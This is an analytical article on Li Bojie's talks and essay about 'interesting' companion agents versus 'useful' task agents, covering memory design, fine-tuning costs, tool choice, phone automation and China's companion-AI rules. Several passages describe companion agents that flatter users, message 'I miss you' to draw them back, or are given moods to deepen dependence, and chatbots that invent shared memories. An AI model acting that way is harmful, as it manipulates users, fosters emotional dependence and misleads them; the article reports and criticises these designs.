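# Li Bojie's essay and talk "Should AI agents be more interesting or more useful"

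## The talks, the essay and how they were received

Li Bojie, a Chinese computer scientist and start-up founder, asked "Should AI agents be more interesting or more useful?" in two talks and a long essay between December 2023 and March 2024. An AI agent is a program built on a language model that keeps some state and acts over several steps, whereas a plain chatbot gives one reply and stops. Li called agents interesting if they were made to be like a person, with personality, emotion and memory, such as a companion or a game character, and useful if they were made to complete tasks at work or in daily life. He argued that the most valuable agent would be both, and that almost nobody had built one.

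Agents were popular among Chinese start-ups at the time. In *The Next Stop for Generative AI*, Li (2024) told his audience that over half of the more than 70 projects at one roadshow were related to agents.

### Li and his company

Li came to AI from computer systems. In the essay, Li (2024) says he studied at the University of Science and Technology of China (USTC) from 2010, did a joint doctorate at USTC and Microsoft Research Asia from 2014 to 2019, and then worked at Huawei until 2023. His dissertation was about making data centres faster with programmable network cards. Huawei hired him in the first round of its "genius youth" programme, which took fewer than 20 people between 2019 and 2021, according to the USTC Alumni Foundation. His training shows in the essay, where he calculates delays in tenths of a second and prices per thousand characters of speech.

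His interest in human-like agents predated the company. In a podcast interview, *R&D Positions Must Embrace AI, Then Spend the Remaining Time Doing Experiments*, Li (2024) traced it to a lecture in early 2017. The lecturer recommended the film *Her*, whose hero falls in love with his operating system, and an episode of the series *Black Mirror* in which a widow orders a digital copy of her dead partner. Li had just gone through a break-up and had 100,000 chat messages from the relationship. He bought dozens of graphics cards, put them in a Beijing basement and tried to train a model on the messages, but it worked badly. He mostly used the cards to mine cryptocurrency, and sold them at a small profit.

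In July 2023 Li and some former classmates started a company, soon named Logenic AI. One co-founder had worked at Berkeley on Vicuna, an early open chat model. That November, in *Chat to the left, Agent to the right*, Li (2023) told investors that the firm worked mainly on companion agents. A few weeks later he argued that the market lacked agents with real memory and personality, a gap that his own firm proposed to fill.

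In an interview with the technology outlet Jiazi Light Year for a survey by Liu, Suhoi and Zhao (2024), Li described his business as AI infrastructure, the layer between models and applications. He chose it because language models were too expensive for consumer products and too unreliable for business ones. From December 2023 he also mentored about 80 students, most of them undergraduates, who built agents of both kinds, interesting and useful, including a player of the party game Werewolf and an assistant for company record systems. He later admitted to the podcast host that he and his co-founder had picked the name Logenic before thinking through what they wanted to do.

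### Four versions

Li gave the earliest version of the talk on 5 November 2023, at an investor event about AI and the overseas plans of Chinese start-ups. He went through seven challenges for agents: multimodality (handling images, sound and video as well as text), memory, task planning, personality, emotion, cost and evaluation. He did not yet ask whether agents should be more interesting or more useful, but the two kinds of agent appear near the end, under evaluation. He suggested testing task-solvers on computer-security puzzles, and having companion bots chat with one another for 100 rounds and then rate their partners. His English slides, *Challenges in AI Agents* (Li, 2023), follow the same list.

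On 21 December, Li gave a two-hour talk titled "The Next Stop for AI Agents: Interesting or Useful?" to USTC alumni and students at a computing centre of the Chinese Academy of Sciences in Beijing. Nearly 200 people attended in person or online. On 6 January 2024 he gave a 15-minute version at a salon held by Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. The transcript of the shorter talk includes the essay's framing and most of its examples, but few of its many calculations. It also records the objection of a panel guest who thought interesting agents would be worth more.

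Li's site, 01.me, dates the essay 29 March 2024. According to a note at the top, it is mainly an organised and expanded version of the December talk and runs to about 40,000 words, which for a Chinese text means characters. Li kept the spoken opening, in which he tells the audience that his slides are black because Professor Tang Xiao'ou had died seven days before. He also updated the text, but labelled only some of the updates. He notes that OpenAI's video model Sora had not come out when he spoke and that a better method of voice cloning had since appeared. The passage on memory, however, has no such label, though it mentions a new ChatGPT memory feature that OpenAI began testing only in February 2024. A reader therefore cannot always tell whether a claim dates from December or March.

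The English text on the site is a translation, and its wording is inconsistent. The title and first heading use "entertaining", while later passages use "interesting". Similarly, one heading has "good-looking shell" and another has "good-looking skin". "Entertaining" and "interesting" most likely both translate *youqu*, a Chinese word that can mean interesting, amusing or fun.

The English texts differ in more than wording on the income of Character.AI, a service on which people chat with imitations of celebrities and fictional characters. Li puts it at tens of millions of dollars a month in the Zhihu transcript and at a few hundred thousand in the essay. The essay's figure is at least consistent with Li's explanation that it equals a few tens of thousands of paying users, since that comes to roughly ten dollars each.

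### The terms Li relies on

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, units of about a word or part of one, and its provider usually charges by the token. The model produces its answer one token at a time, using only the text inside its context window, which has a fixed maximum length. It can't use earlier conversation that no longer fits. Li said in November that this was the main reason character agents invented a first meeting when a user asked how they had met. A false statement that a model presents as fact, such as this invented meeting, is called a hallucination. In a useful agent, the same fault might produce a wrong salary figure in a report.

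The prompt is the text that a developer or user gives the model at the time of use, and it can describe the character the model should play. To make a crude imitation of Elon Musk, a developer writes a page about him, adds a few sample dialogues and sends all of it to the model with each message. According to Li's November slides, many agent start-ups did little more than this.

The alternative, fine-tuning, takes more work. The developer trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, such as Musk's own posts and interviews, which changes the model's weights, the stored numbers it computes with. The character is then part of the model, so the developer does not have to describe it in every prompt.

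Developers face a similar choice with memory. If the context window is long enough, they can put the whole history of a friendship into the prompt, but they then pay for every token of it with each message. With retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the program searches the stored history for passages relevant to the current message and adds only those to the prompt.

Operators can also make long prompts cheaper by using a KV cache. As a model processes text, it computes intermediate results for each token, known as keys and values, and uses them whenever it generates a new token. If the operator stores these results in the cache, the model need not process the same text again. But the cache takes up a lot of computer memory, and it grows with the length of the text. Much of Li's technical argument depends on whether it is cheaper to keep a character's past in the prompt, in a searchable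 store or in the weights.

### Two axes and a nearly empty quarter

Li arranged the field of late 2023 along two axes. The horizontal axis runs from human-like to tool-like, and the vertical axis runs from fast to slow thinking. The terms "fast" and "slow" thinking come from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, but Li used them loosely. For him, fast thinking covered perception, speech and immediate replies, while slow thinking covered planning, memory and multi-step reasoning, in which a system tracks its progress and decides what to do next.

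| | Tool-like | Human-like |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow thinking** | AutoGPT, MetaGPT | Samantha in *Her* (fiction); Stanford's simulated town, in part |
| **Fast thinking** | ChatGPT, Stable Diffusion | Character.AI, Pi, Talkie |

Li classed ChatGPT and the image generator Stable Diffusion as fast tools because they responded to requests and never approached the user on their own. Character.AI and its rivals Pi and Talkie imitated a person but did not solve complex tasks and, Li wrote, lacked long-term memory. AutoGPT broke a large task into stages and worked through them, while MetaGPT divided a programming job among simulated members of a software team. Li counted both as early forms of slow thinking. In November he had told investors that AutoGPT usually failed when it had to look up the weather on a web page.

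Li found almost no products in the remaining quadrant, for agents that are human-like and think slowly. He observed that most of the AI in science-fiction films belongs there, and he took Samantha, from the film *Her*, as his model. She is primarily an operating system that sorts the hero's email and deals with his practical problems, but she also remembers and has feelings, and he falls in love with her. Li wanted to work towards agents like her, and disagreed with the view of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that AI should be a tool.

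The closest real system Li could name was Stanford's simulated town, a research project in which characters run by a language model go about their days and talk to one another. Li thought it not very interesting, because no real people took part and the characters followed a preset schedule. This was somewhat unfair, since the characters used the language model to plan their own days and changed their plans when something happened, and a user could talk to them. Still, it was a demonstration, and nobody could have used it as a companion or an assistant.

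Li argued that the quarter was so empty because human-like agents were easy to launch but hard to do well. Anyone could create a character with a prompt, but memory, emotion and an inner state that continues between messages took engineering that most firms had not done. Users talked to each character for 10 or 20 minutes and then had nothing left to say. The makers of tools had neglected memory too, so a coding or office assistant had no record of its user's past work or preferences.

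The chart seems broadly fair as a description of the products of 2023, but it conflicts with Li's conclusion that the best agent would be both human-like and tool-like. If these are opposite ends of one line, no agent can be at both. Li gets around this by placing Samantha at the human-like end and attributing her usefulness to slow thinking. Usefulness then appears in the chart twice, as the opposite of being human-like and as a result of planning and memory. It would have been clearer to treat being human-like and being useful as separate qualities, each of which an agent can have more or less of. Li in effect does this a few paragraphs later, when he says that general AI needs both.

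Li uses "slow thinking" for remembering, planning and acting without a request, and a system can do one of these without the others. AutoGPT planned but knew nothing about its user. Pi, by Li's account, remembered much better than Character.AI, yet he still put it among the fast systems. The quarter looks emptiest if an agent must do all three to qualify. If good memory were the only test, Pi would already have come close to qualifying.

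### Reception

The recorded reception consists mostly of reprints of the talks. The investor NextCapital published the text of the November talk on its account on WeChat, a Chinese messaging app where organisations also publish articles. The USTC Alumni Foundation reported on the December talk, and Li posted the report on 01.me the next day. The foundation praised his "high level of professional content", but an alumni association had co-organised the evening. Much of the report describes a rapid question round in which Li, without notes, answered more than ten questions from alumni in 20 minutes.

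Another WeChat account, Baobao Algorithm Notes, carried a third text. Its online summary, *Balancing Fun, Utility, and Slow Thinking*, matches the short Zhihu talk, including the remark about an agent that must choose among thousands of tools, and restates Li's points without judging them. The Jiazi Light Year survey came out in February 2024, before the essay. Li was one of more than 30 people in it, and he mentioned progress in "both interesting and useful directions" in a single line, without referring to his talks.

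Chinese technology media appear to have published no reviews of the essay, critical replies to it or readership figures. The only recorded disagreement came from the Zhihu panel guest, and it predates the essay. Readers may well have argued about the essay on WeChat or Zhihu, which search engines cover poorly, but there is no basis for calling it widely read or influential. Li did receive heavy press coverage in July 2026, but it concerned his complaint about a job interview at the AI company DeepSeek, not the essay. The complaint reached the trending list of the social network Weibo, as iFeng Tech's *被天才少年指责“最不专业”的DeepSeek，面试到底是什么水平？* (2026) recounts.

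## The case for human-like agents: personality and memory

Li's case for human-like agents starts from how badly existing ones imitated people. In 2023 Li asked the Elon Musk character on Character.AI the same question five times. It never got annoyed, and it gave much the same answer each time, as if the question were new. When he asked whether it remembered their first meeting, it made one up. When he asked who it was, it sometimes said it was OpenAI's GPT and sometimes Donald Trump.

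In his November 2023 slides, Li attributed the five patient answers to a lack of memory and emotions. Memory is probably the smaller factor. Five short questions fit easily into a context window, so the model almost certainly had the earlier ones in its prompt. More likely, it had learned in training to answer every question politely. The confusion about its name is a separate fault that developers could fix. Vicuna's developers, for instance, had fine-tuned their model on examples of who it was and who had made it. Li therefore didn't accept the excuse that AI-written text had polluted the training data.

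### Personality in the weights

Li thought a character prompt of a few thousand words could not capture a person's history, memories and character, so he proposed fine-tuning instead. His main example was a digital Trump, trained on 30,000 of Trump's tweets.

A model trained only on Trump's tweets learns how he talks but few of the facts of his life. Encyclopedia articles and news reports contain those facts, but in the third person, so a model trained only on them sounds like a writer describing Trump. Li's firm therefore trained in two steps. It first fine-tuned the model on conversational text, such as tweets or chat logs, to give it the person's way of speaking. It then turned the factual text into questions with first-person answers and fine-tuned the model on those. For example, a sentence about the 2016 election might become a question about how Trump won, with an answer that begins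 with "I". According to the slides, GPT-4 can write these questions and answers, and each question can appear in several wordings. Li estimated that preparing a character cost thousands of dollars by hand and tens of dollars with automation.

Li avoided models already tuned for chat, such as Meta's LLaMA-2 Chat, because their replies were long and formal, like an assistant's. His firm instead trained the untuned versions of LLaMA or Mistral on film subtitles and public group chats before giving them a particular character.

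As evidence, Li compared his Trump model's answers with Character.AI's on three questions, including whether Trump would like to swap lives with Musk. Li thought his version was much more like Trump, but a few screenshots chosen by the seller are weak evidence, and they mostly test style. The second step is more worrying because GPT-4 writes answers that Trump never gave, and the fine-tuned model then presents them as his memories.

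Li granted that a developer could get the same likeness by putting all 30,000 tweets into the prompt. His objection was the cost. For a rough comparison he assumed a million tokens of text and LLaMA-2 70B, an open model with 70 billion weights. For every token, the KV cache holds a key and a value in each of the model's 80 layers. Each key and each value consists of 8 × 128 numbers, and each number takes up 2 bytes:

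2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes, or about 0.33 MB per token

A million tokens therefore need a cache of about 330 GB, close to Li's figure of 300 GB and more than twice the model's own 140 GB. Fine-tuning would instead add about 1% to the model's weights. Li put this at several hundred megabytes, but 1% of 140 GB is 1.4 GB. The slip hardly matters, since the cache would still be more than 200 times larger.

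His estimates of speed are looser. He wrote that swapping the add-on in and out takes about 40% of the whole process and so roughly doubles the cost, but 40% of the total implies an increase of about two thirds. He also assumed that, without optimisation, a model takes 250 times as long to respond with a million tokens of context as with 4,000. That holds only for attention, the step that compares each new token with all the earlier ones. The computer also has to read the weights for each new token, however long the context is. For a single user, it reads about 141 GB per token with the short context and 470 GB with the long one, which is only about three times as much. The gap grows when an operator serves many users together, because they share one reading of the weights. On the other hand, everyone who talks to the same Trump agent could share one stored copy of the tweets' cache, which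 Li's comparison leaves out.

Fine-tuning still looks like the cheaper of these two options. But retrieval, which Li recommends elsewhere in the essay, is also cheap and would give the model Trump's actual words. Li would presumably reply that a handful of examples doesn't teach a model someone's manner, since he thought personality and speaking style were hard to convey through any prompt.

### A memory made of summaries

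Li distinguished procedural memory, in which he included personality and speaking style, from factual memory, such as when two people first met. He left procedural memory to fine-tuning. He thought a stored chat log was the wrong model for factual memory, because people don't look through a transcript while they talk, and they also remember what they thought and felt. A person remembers whether an ambiguous remark made them angry, but an agent that has only the transcript must work this out again each time and may reach a different answer.

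His design combines summaries with retrieval:

1. The program cuts the chat log into segments, and a language model summarises each one. The model also receives the previous segment's summary, so that it can tell what "he" or "that plan" refers to.
2. The model groups the material by topic and keeps a running summary of each topic, which it revises after new conversations. Otherwise five discussions of the same question would leave five summaries, most of them out of date.
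3. The model also maintains an overview of the user's basic details, interests and character. A summary of a single chat often omits these, though they matter in almost every chat.
4. When the user writes, the program searches the segment and topic summaries in two ways. A vector database finds passages with a similar meaning, so a question about "my operation" can turn up a note about surgery. An inverted index finds exact words, which works better for names and other details.
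5. A ranking step orders the results and keeps the best few. Topic summaries get extra weight because they contain more information for their length.
6. The program builds the prompt from the character description, the overview, the recent conversation and the retrieved summaries.

Li preferred this to a very long context mainly because of the price. GPT-4 Turbo could take in 128,000 tokens, but one request of that length cost $1.28. If stored caches became cheap enough, he thought, long context could let an agent remember better than a human, though a friend who recalls what you ate one morning a year ago might seem a bit abnormal.

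Compression can also make mistakes persist, because the model writes new summaries partly from old ones. A mistake in the overview goes into every prompt. Li called the design simple and effective but gave no measurements.

He also wanted agents to carry knowledge from one user to another. If Alice tells the agent a fact, it should be able to use that fact with Bob, but if she tells it a secret, it should generally keep it from him. Li's solution was to retrieve other people's memories as well, rank the current user's highest, and have the model follow "social rules" when it writes its reply. This puts Alice's secret into the prompt for Bob's conversation and relies on the model not to reveal it. It would be much safer for the program to check what Bob is allowed to know before it retrieves anything.

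In late 2026, at least one large company still found the general approach effective. 机器之心's *对谈千问蒋冠军* (2026) is an interview with Jiang Guanjun, who leads work on AI algorithms for Alibaba's Qwen app, about a personal agent then in invitation-only testing. Jiang said that plain text was still an effective way to store memories, and that it was harder to decide what to keep, in how much detail and for how long. For example, if a user mentions a monthly salary of 8,000 yuan, the agent could store the figure or only the fact that the user has a steady income. The team also condenses old conversations into memories. Jiang said this and other trimming had cut the amount of context in Qwen's tasks by about 40%.

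Jiang's account adds a way to leave memories out, which Li's design largely lacks. Suppose a user has talked about retirement and about a grown-up child without a job. Both are relevant if the user later asks about the child's job prospects, but an agent that brings them up when asked about the weather is a nuisance. Memories also have to expire when circumstances change. Li updated his topic summaries for this reason, but he was mostly concerned with finding the right memory. He had also presented memory mainly as part of an interesting agent's "soul", whereas in Qwen's case it serves a useful agent that books tickets and pursues refunds.

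### Private thoughts and unprompted messages

In the chat interfaces of 2023, everything the model wrote went to the user, so it had nowhere to record private thoughts. Li proposed a special marker for them, like the markers that already separated the user's text from the model's. Text after this marker would stay inside the system as working memory and describe the agent's current view of itself and the user. In 2018 he had worked on a cruder version for Microsoft's chatbot Xiaoice. It kept one list of numbers for the user's state and another for its own, including mood, interests and age, so Xiaoice could at least give the same age every time.

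In Li's example, a user mentions a hospital visit the next day, and the agent records it in its working memory. A timer starts the model once an hour and supplies the current time and the working memory. The next day the model writes a message asking how the visit went, and records that it has asked so that it won't ask again if the user hasn't replied by the next hour. Li thought this wasn't difficult at all. The engineering is indeed simple, but 24 model calls a day seem wasteful when one scheduled reminder would do.

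Deciding which messages are welcome is harder. In November 2026 Jiang said unprompted help was still at an early stage, and Qwen limited it to cases with clear dates, such as a medical check-up. Jiang added that an agent should not keep raising an illness that the user would rather not discuss, so even the hospital example is only easy if the visit is routine. Li saw part of the problem, warning that users would treat an agent's messages as spam if it started sending them content after only a few exchanges. Yet his list of ways to start a conversation also includes "I miss you", which is harder to defend than a question about the hospital because the product's maker profits when people return to it.

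### Person or tool

Li called his long-term goal "digital life" and contrasted it with Altman's view of AI as a tool, but cited no source for that view. The closest match is Altman's testimony to a US Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023. Asked about jobs, Altman said it was important to think of GPT-4 as "a tool, not a creature", according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*. He explained to reporters the same day that it was "so tempting to anthropomorphize it", as Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman speaks after congressional hearing on AI* reports.

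If this is the remark Li had in mind, the two men disagree less than he suggests. Altman was telling people how to regard an existing model, while Li was describing a product he wanted to build. A company could give a program moods and memories and still regard it as a tool. But Li's design would make the mistake Altman was warning against much easier to make.

In the January talk, Li said the value of digital life lies in "making everyone's time infinite". A celebrity has no time to talk to every fan, but a celebrity's avatar does. He argued that many kinds of scarcity in human society come down to a scarcity of time. This seems to conflate conversation with the celebrity's attention, which is presumably what was scarce. The fan gets only the conversation. The fan's own time also remains finite, and talking to the avatar uses some of it.

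In December Li had gone further, hoping that digital avatars would give people eternal life and end the sorrow of parting. One of his own examples counts against this, because the widow in the *Black Mirror* episode finds that the copy of her partner isn't right and locks it in the attic. Li also suggested that good memory could be the beginning of self-awareness in AI. His design offers little support for that, since a timer and a text file are enough to produce the message about the hospital.

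### Dependence and the rules for companions

Li conceded that people would disagree about whether it was good to lose oneself in a perfect virtual partner. The evidence since then is worrying but rough. *给“AI陪伴”划定安全边界* (人民日报海外版, 2026), an article in the overseas edition of the *People's Daily*, reports a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 pupils by Sun Hongyan's team at the China Youth and Children Research Center. Over 60% had used AI, and nearly half turned to it when something troubled them. *给AI的“人情味”划条红线* (董, 2026), a newspaper commentary, cites a hospital team's study of more than 40,000 pupils in Wenzhou, which found that overuse of AI disrupted normal life for about 13%.

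Neither survey establishes that AI made children lonelier, because lonely children may use it more. The Wenzhou figure also covers AI in general, not just companions. On the most serious harms, 张 (2026), in *从“功能漂移”到“成本倒逼”*, cites a review of 71 news articles that described 36 mental-health crises, including suicides and psychiatric admissions. Journalists pick out the worst cases, so nobody can calculate a rate from these articles.

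Sun thinks children become dependent on AI partly because it always responds, flatters them and never rejects them. Li also objected to agents that never refused or upset anyone, but because he thought that agents without mood swings would struggle to form deep relationships. An agent that became annoyed at the fifth repetition might well teach a child more about other people than one that never did. But Li wanted agents to become annoyed because it would strengthen the bond, and a stronger bond could also mean more dependence.

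China now regulates such bonds. Its rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026, and Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains them. They cover services that simulate a human personality to provide ongoing emotional interaction. Providers must not induce emotional dependence or design a service to replace real social contact. They must make clear that the user is talking to an AI, and must not try to prolong the conversation when the user wants to leave. They may not offer minors a virtual partner or family member. They generally may not share a user's conversations with third parties without that user's explicit consent, which could rule out much of Li's plan to pool memories between Alice and Bob. The fines are small, at most 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), but regulators can also order a provider to stop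 the service.

The scope of the rules matters most for Li's argument, because regulators have drawn a line close to his own between interesting and useful agents. The rules exempt work assistants, customer service and similar products that involve no ongoing emotional interaction, and put extra duties on the interesting agents. Read literally, they would cover Samantha because of the love affair. On 张's reading, however, they cover only services whose core aim is an emotional relationship, and Samantha is primarily an operating system. Li noted that only 10% of users in the film fell in love with their operating systems. 张 also doubts that regulators can divide services by type, since general chatbots such as ChatGPT can cause dependence too. Li's ideal agent would be even harder to classify because it is meant to be both interesting and useful.

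The United States has no equivalent national law. Just Security describes the state laws as fragmented and focused on child protection and suicide prevention, and argues for treating emotional dependence as a risk at every age. In China, the legal scholars 董 and 汪 (2026) likewise want regulators to consider users' mental condition when deciding who needs special protection.

### Imitation and ownership

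The people whom agents imitate also have interests, but Li describes using people's voices and social-media profiles without mentioning their permission. He treats it as a data problem that celebrities won't come to a studio to record their voices. His firm's software extracted the voices from YouTube interviews and filtered out noise and other speakers. In an experiment on matching personalities, he also gave a model the public profiles of women he knew, and his former girlfriend came out as the best match.

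Public figures have to put up with some imitation, but Li's method goes beyond mimicry when it generates first-person answers to questions the person was never asked. The objection is stronger for private people. A chat log like the one Li trained on in 2017 has two authors, and one can't consent for the other. Chinese regulators have begun to address part of this area with draft rules on digital virtual humans, published for comment (law firm 汉坤, 2026).

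Li was concerned about control mostly for users' sake. He argued that they can truly own an agent only if it runs on an open model, one whose weights anyone can download. If a company shuts down a closed model, every agent built on it stops working. With an open model, a user who buys a graphics card can keep the agent running even without an internet connection. Li's own firm built on open models, so the argument served his interests, but it is correct about the weights.

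However, Li's agents needed more than a base model. They also needed the character add-on, the stored memories and the program that connects them. Elsewhere in the essay, he calls this external system the "moat" that protects an AI company from competitors. A company that relies on the moat has little reason to give it to users, and a user who has only the base model loses the companion.

Chinese law gives users only part of what they would need. In 法治日报's *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法》施行 “机械陪伴者”如何通过伦理安全关* (2026), an interview about companion robots, the law professor Zhang Li says that "data belongs to the user" expresses a value but is imprecise as law. Users have rights over their personal information, but a company may keep model weights that it has lawfully produced. The new rules entitle users to copy and delete their chat history. Such a right would suit memories stored as written summaries,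 because a user can read them, take them elsewhere or delete a line, whereas a personality trained into the weights can't be edited line by line.

Zhang Li also recommends that companion robots process data on the device wherever possible. Li Bojie has moved in the same direction. In *OpenClaw 与 Agent 的未来* (March 2026), Li, by then chief scientist at another company, Pine AI, suggested that ordinary phones might be able to run models of the current standard within three years, with no data leaving the device. No company could shut down a companion that ran this way, but no provider could remind its user of the time after two hours or call an emergency contact if the user talked of suicide.

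## The case for task-solving agents: planning, tools and reliability

Li thought that an agent's interesting qualities came mostly from the system around the model. He argued that no text model, however good, could by itself answer a voice call within 1.5 seconds or remember a user for years. Useful agents had to plan, follow complicated instructions, choose tools and avoid hallucinations, and Li believed that these abilities depended mainly on the base model. He cited the computer scientist Richard Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* for the view that greater computing power eventually beats hand-built solutions. In his view, developers of useful agents could work around some of a weak model's faults, but would mostly have to wait for a stronger one. As a founder who sold interesting agents, Li had a commercial interest in this conclusion, though some of his examples support it.

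### The junior employee

Li compared the models of 2023 to a junior employee who works very fast but makes too many mistakes. Such a model could read several hundred thousand words in seconds and answer over 90% of questions about the details, and its knowledge covered more subjects than any person's. Li would let it write routine database code, but not design a system's architecture or do cutting-edge research. He recalled a senior Huawei executive's remark that experts in a field find the model dumb, while novices find it smart. Novices are also the least able to notice its mistakes, so Li wanted a person to review the work and make the final decision.

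One of Li's examples of a job that suits this arrangement well is collecting the names, email addresses and research areas of university staff from their home pages. A conventional program needs about an hour of development for each page layout, and can fail if someone writes "AT" instead of the @ sign. A language model can read the page directly, and anyone can check the result against the same page.

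Li's main reliability example is an assistant for company record systems, which he had explored at Huawei. A user might ask it for a department's average pay over the past ten months. Because models handle large amounts of data badly, the model only translates the question into SQL, a database query language, and the database does the calculation. Li said the model wrote the wrong query more than 5% of the time, and that some errors remained even after repeated attempts. At that rate, a manager who asks 100 questions gets about five wrong answers, and can't tell which they are because the user can't read SQL and sees only a plausible number. Li thought even a 1% error rate would make the product hard to sell.

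Li doesn't describe the test behind the 5% figure, and he adds that GPT-4 was much more accurate than the models he first used. But the argument doesn't depend on the exact number. If the assistant makes errors that the user can't see, someone else has to check its queries, so it saves less work.

In the student project that Li mentored, beginners nevertheless built such an assistant from scratch. It handled 10 requests to read data and 7 to add, delete or change it. Li estimated that a programmer would need at least a week to build the same functions as screens and buttons. This shows that the approach was practical, but 17 requests are too few to judge reliability well. A model with a 5% error rate would handle all 17 correctly about 42% of the time. The seven requests that modify data also carry more risk, because a mistake in one corrupts the records.

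### Planning and search

AutoGPT failed to look up the weather partly because it lacked common sense. It first looked for weather services that a program could query, read their manuals and wrote code to call them. The calls failed because the services charged for access, but AutoGPT kept trying others and never asked the user for help. It then found the right web pages but couldn't extract the temperature, because the HTML code was too messy and the plain text mixed temperatures for different cities and times. Li found that GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that could read images, could easily read the temperature from a screenshot of the same page.

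Another example is the question "How many floors are in the castle David Gregory inherited?", which no single search answers. A person would first find out which castle it was, then look up how many floors it has. A program that searches for the whole question may find an article about a different castle and use the number given there. Li's method shows the model a few examples of how to split up such questions. The model writes the first search, reads the results alongside the original question and writes the next search, until it judges that it can answer. To reduce errors, it must quote the passage it relies on and compare it with the question before giving a number. The method's weakness is that the model itself decides when it has enough information.

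Li concluded that planning depends largely on the base model, but the weather example only partly supports this. The model should have taken into account that many services cost money, but the developer also chose to give it HTML instead of a picture. Li acknowledged that the developer could have made the program request help after a few failures. Better engineering around the same model would probably have solved much of the problem.

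His later work supports the same conclusion. Li returned to the weather lookup in slides from June 2025, *能办成事的 Agent* ("Agents that get things done"). By then an agent could do it, but it needed nine steps and 47 seconds. Li's solution was for the agent to write a small program after its first success and use it to repeat the fixed steps without calling the model. The model only chooses the program at the start and reads the temperature at the end. This cut the time to 10 seconds. The same method cut a 240-step flight booking on an airline's website from 19 minutes to 4. The company that built the system chose these two examples, but the gain came from engineering rather than a better base model.

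### Choosing tools and checking answers

In February 2024, ChatGPT had a handful of tools, including a browser, an image generator and a Python interpreter, and its prompt contained instructions for each. Li asked how a model could choose among tens of thousands of tools, when their instructions would never all fit in the prompt.

Developers could fine-tune the model on examples of tool use. This teaches it when to use a tool, which is often hard to put into words. For example, a model that is bad at arithmetic has to learn to use a calculator. But the developers have to train the model again whenever the tools change. They could instead use retrieval to add only the manuals relevant to the user's request, so that a new tool needs only a new manual. However, the search happens before the model starts work. If a user asks a physics question that doesn't mention arithmetic, the search may leave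 out the calculator that the model needs halfway through.

Li (2025), in *Agent 的两朵乌云* ("Two dark clouds over agents"), described MCP-Zero, a research system that addresses this flaw. The agent can request a tool mid-task by naming the service and operation it needs, and the program searches for a match. The collection had 2,797 tools, whose descriptions would have taken up 248,000 tokens. On one test, the method used 98% fewer tokens than loading everything. However, the agent must still recognize that it needs a calculator, so some of the case for fine-tuning remains.

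Li discussed two checks against hallucination. In fact-checking, the program searches for source passages related to an answer, and a model judges whether they support it. This can catch invented claims but not irrelevant answers. If someone asks for the capital of China and the model replies that China has a long history, the answer will pass because the sources support it. The sources may also be wrong. The other check, from the SelfCheckGPT paper, generates several answers and keeps the most consistent one. It catches occasional slips but not mistakes that the model makes every time. For example, Li asked GPT-3.5 to tell the story of Lin Daiyu, the frail heroine of *Dream of the Red Chamber*, uprooting a willow. That feat belongs to a monk in a different novel, but the model almost always invented much the same tale about Lin.

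Neither check would be much help to the manager who wants the average salary. No document contains the answer, and if the model is wrong about how the company records bonuses, it may repeat the mistake in every query.

### Operating a phone

Li described two ways for an agent to use phone apps. In the first, which Tencent's AppAgent used, a program sends a model a screenshot and a note of progress so far. The model picks the next action, the program simulates the tap, and the cycle repeats until the model marks the task complete. This needs no help from the phone's maker, but the models of the time missed small checkboxes and handled long text poorly.

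The alternative is to read the element tree, a structured description of the buttons and text on the screen. This is cheaper and more accurate, but it requires deep access to the operating system, which in practice only phone makers have. Models' training data had also included very few element trees. Li thought the tree was the better long-term solution and advised start-ups to leave phone assistants to the phone makers.

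He later changed his mind about part of this, and the June 2025 slides say that agents with only the element tree do much worse on complex interfaces. Screenshots were still slow, at about 2,000 tokens each and three to four seconds per click. In October Li added that models could often identify the right button but couldn't give its position accurately. Numbering every clickable item doesn't help much on a screen such as Gmail's, which has hundreds. He proposed a small second model that would move the pointer and correct its aim in about a tenth of a second. The tree was still useful for the recorded routines, which find a button by its identifier and so still work if the button moves.

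### Whether apps would open themselves

Li predicted that once phone assistants became standard, apps would "definitely" provide interfaces for them. An assistant would request specific data and the app would return it, so people's data would no longer be confined to separate apps. He added that whether the large app companies would cooperate was a commercial question.

The dispute over ByteDance's Doubao assistant has since tested this prediction. In December 2025 the phone maker Nubia released a phone on which Doubao read the screen and simulated taps. According to 虎嗅's *豆包手机与超级App围墙的第二次交锋* (2026), Doubao used a permission that Android normally reserves for the system, and within days WeChat, the shopping app Taobao and several banking apps were triggering security checks or refusing logins. A WeChat representative said the company had taken no specific action and that existing security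 controls may have been responsible.

For the second phone, in September 2026, ByteDance asked developers in advance and gave them 30 days to object. Doubao would then gradually start to operate apps whose owners had not responded. Yicai Global's *WeChat, Taobao, Honor of Kings Among 151 Apps to Reject Doubao Phone* (2026) counted 65 refusals from Tencent's group of apps and 23 from Alibaba's. Even the AI apps DeepSeek and Kimi refused. 定焦One's *被半个互联网拒绝，豆包手机有解吗？* (2026) put the total at 155 refusals, and found that the assistant worked reliably mainly in apps from ByteDance and from Nubia's parent company. The assistant could also compare prices and fill a basket on the shopping site JD.com, but left payment to the user.

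The commercial reason is fairly clear. If a user asks for shoes and the assistant chooses the shop, nobody sees the advertisements that sellers paid for. 钛媒体's *算力不再是AI Agent的天花板，生态围墙才是？*, a contributed opinion piece from November 2026, argues that the barriers are commercial and no longer technical, which is a bit too simple because there are also concerns about liability and safety. The same piece notes that banks don't know who is responsible when an automated payment goes wrong, and Tencent's head, Ma Huateng, has called it extremely unsafe to send recordings of users' screens to the cloud. But Alibaba lets its own assistant, Qwen, place orders through Taobao while refusing Doubao, so safety can't be the whole explanation.

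Apps have given AI assistants access where the apps can set the terms. In June 2026, WeChat began to accept commands from phone makers' assistants. *WeChat to take commands from AI assistants in major shift for Tencent* (Chang, 2026) describes this as a reversal of its past reluctance. When 爱范儿 tested the feature in *微信终于要给 AI 手机开门了* (2026), an assistant could send text, start calls and open the payment code, but couldn't send pictures or transfer money. The company StepFun took a similar approach with a phone whose assistant uses only interfaces that apps provide. Nearly 100 firms agreed to cooperate, but the delivery company Meituan offered its errand service and withheld food delivery.

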